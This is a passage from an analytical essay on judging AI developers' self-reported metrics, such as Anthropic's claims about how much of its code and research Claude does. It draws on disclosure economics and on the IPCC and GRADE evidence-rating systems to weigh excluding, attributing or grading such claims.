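Anthropic stated in its prospectus that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

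| | Over 90% of code contributions | 26% of research work |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in being believed | Strong with investors, who may see it as proof of the product | Mixed. The figure supports Anthropic's call to slow the frontier but also advertises Claude |
| Cost of being caught | High for a gross exaggeration, which most engineers would notice | Lower for now, but Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics |
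| Liability | Securities law, fully once the registration takes effect | SB 53 only if the figure counts as a statement about catastrophic risk |
| Precision | A floor, with no definition of "contribution" | An exact figure that depends on a judgement about who "led" the work |
| Past accuracy | Earlier company figures point the same way, but no outsider has confirmed them | METR found an earlier staff survey by Anthropic to be weak evidence |

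METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This criticism is a reason to examine Anthropic's internal productivity measurements closely, but it is not a finding that the company reported its results falsely.

The prospectus allows a partial check on the code claim. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and that the company did not specify what counts as a contribution. If people wrote all the code in 2024 and Claude now wrote exactly 90%, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as before (10% of 45). That seems implausible, since engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work.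 For hand-written code not to have increased, Claude's share would have to be at least 97.8% (1 − 1/45). "Over 90%" is compatible with that, but the two figures fit best if the true share is near 98% or if Anthropic measured "contributions" and volume differently.

A third figure is harder to reconcile. By July, Anthropic had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of the company's individual researchers. The jump from eight to 45 could reflect rapid growth, a different baseline or a different way of counting. Outsiders cannot tell which, though a one-sentence definition of the measure would have made it clear.

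The 90% figure is also one of three similar statements by Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the company's earlier figure, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quoted its August statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production. Because all three come from the same company, they cannot confirm one another. Still, given how many employees could contradict them, they make it very probable that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The evidence for 90% in particular is much weaker.

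None of these figures measures how fast research is going. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated only a doubling in the pace of model improvement.

That estimate is consistent with the 26% but does almost nothing to confirm it. Suppose people did as much research as before and the work Claude led came on top. If Claude led 26% of the total, output would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times its former level. That is within the range of speed-ups in METR's analyses, 1.1 to 2.9, but so is the result for any share between 9% and 66%. The comparison also ignores AI's help with work that people led, and treats better models as if they were more research.

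METR's assessment supports the general direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. An assessor can reasonably conclude that Claude's role in research grew a lot in 2026. The growth from under 1% to 26% is less certain than it looks, because a change in the rating model or its instructions between February and August could have produced some of it.

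An outside team could check this directly with fairly little effort by drawing 200 pieces of work at random and having experts judge who had led each one. If the true share were 26%, the estimate would have a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, small enough to tell 26% from 10% or 50%. The experts would first have to agree on what "led" means, which might take longer than the rating.

A related statement looks more like an admission. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic saying it was close to its threshold for drastically faster progress. A company gains little with regulators by announcing that it is about to cross a line it drew for safety reasons, though it may gain a lot with potential investors. An assessor should give the statement more weight than ordinary publicity, but much less than the 20-to-1 admission in the invented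 example.

### Whether silence is bad news

Economists have argued that readers should assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality.

Suppose five developers have each measured how often their model refuses dangerous requests, and the results are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average, 70%, for every model. The developers with 80% and 90% then gain by publishing. Readers work out that the silent three average 60%, so the developer with 70% publishes too. The remaining two average 55%, so the developer with 60% also publishes. Only the developer with 50% stays silent, and readers can infer its result from that silence.

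The argument needs at least four premises, and each can fail.

Readers can treat silence as a sign of bad news only if they know the developer has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some firms may have nothing to disclose, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Safety testing often works like this. If a model report doesn't mention a chemical weapons test, the developer may have withheld a bad result or never run the test.

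Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, firms may withhold middling news as well as bad news, so silence is weaker evidence that the news is bad. AI developers have similar reasons to stay silent, since disclosure could help rivals or help someone build a weapon. Liability for false statements gives them another reason if silence goes unpunished. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

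The third premise, that a developer can stay silent but cannot lie, is the most serious problem for an assessor because it fails whenever outsiders cannot check the developer's claim. If the developer with 50% can announce 90% without risk, neither an announcement nor silence helps distinguish good models from bad ones. The argument from silence therefore works best for facts that the developer could have proved.

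Finally, readers have to notice that information is missing and infer that it is probably unfavorable. In 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published tests of this in laboratory games where one player could truthfully reveal a number or withhold it. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the other players were not suspicious enough. Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory. The low-fat dressings already had labels, while most of the fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share after labels became compulsory, which would not have happened if buyers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled dressings.

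An assessor should treat an omission as a sign of bad news only when the developer almost certainly knew the answer, could have stated it safely and could have backed it up. The omission of a test that appeared in a company's previous two model reports but not in its latest meets those conditions fairly well. So does the missing definition of a code contribution, which Anthropic could easily supply without helping a rival. Legal caution could also explain that omission, but the omission is still a reason to doubt that the most natural definition gives the most flattering number. When every company withholds the same thing, as with full descriptions of elicitation, the omission is weak evidence about any one of them.

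### Exclude, attribute or grade

An assessor can leave out unchecked claims. The best argument for this policy is that a company that wants its figures in an international assessment would have to let somebody examine them first. Exclusion also prevents a weak claim from gaining credibility because an assessment repeated it. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, published a statement that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Its source was a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article. The IPCC acknowledged the error in 2010, after people had repeated the date on the panel's authority. But an AI assessment that excluded every unchecked claim would have almost nothing to report about what happens inside developers, and would omit their damaging admissions as well as their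 favorable claims.

Attribution means reporting a claim and naming who made it. "Anthropic states that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions" is true even if the figure is wrong. Readers learn what the company said and can decide for themselves how strongly its statement supports the claim, and the assessor doesn't have to pretend to know more than they do. The UN panel's "reportedly" is a weaker version because it omits the name. However, attribution treats an admission that hurts the company the same as an empty boast. Later writers may also repeat the claim without the attribution.

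Grading means stating how much confidence the evidence deserves. Of the three policies, only grading gives policymakers the assessor's judgement, which is presumably why they asked for an assessment. It also requires the assessor to give reasons that others can dispute. But a grade can make a guess look like a measurement, and two assessors may grade the same claim differently.

The IPCC combines all three. Its procedures allow authors to use industry reports and other sources outside scientific journals, but they must critically assess the quality of each one and make it available to reviewers. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of results are not acceptable, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources. Anthropic's prospectus would be eligible under these rules. The page with the 26% figure might be, depending on whether it counts as an industry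 report or a blog post, but authors would struggle to assess its quality without the ratings.

The IPCC's 2010 guidance asks authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. A claim from one company has limited evidence, and there is no other evidence for it to agree with. Such scales also depend on readers understanding them. The IPCC has a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means at least 66%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that people took the IPCC's probability terms to be less extreme than intended.

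Medicine's GRADE system gives more guidance on why to mark evidence down. Reviewers rate their certainty about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. At least three of these reasons apply to the 26%. Claude models rated Claude's work, which is a risk of bias. The share of work that AI leads is an indirect measure of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic also chose which metrics to publish.

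GRADE also separates certainty in the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Doctors sometimes strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for instance when a patient might otherwise die. Governments may likewise have good reason to prepare for AI that speeds up its own development, even if an assessor has low confidence in every published figure. It is better for the assessor to report that low confidence than to claim more confidence to justify the preparation.

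Neither system was designed for a source that makes claims about itself, sells the product and is the only one with the data. GRADE reviewers can often compare a drug company's trial with rival trials or with a protocol registered in advance. Someone assessing an AI developer's claim usually has neither, so they should start from a lower rating. The most defensible rule is probably to attribute every unchecked claim to its source, also grade any claim that a finding depends on, and exclude any claim too vague for anyone to say what would make it false.

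The 26% claim could appear in an assessment in any of these forms:

| Policy | Wording |
|---|---|
| Exclude | "How much AI research AI systems now lead is an open question. Developers hold the relevant records, and outsiders have not been able to examine enough of them to support an estimate." |
| Attribute | "Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models." |
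| Grade | "Claude's role in AI research at Anthropic grew substantially during 2026 (medium confidence). It led about a quarter of that work by August (low confidence, because the figure comes from the company, its own models supplied the ratings, and 'led' is open to interpretation)." |
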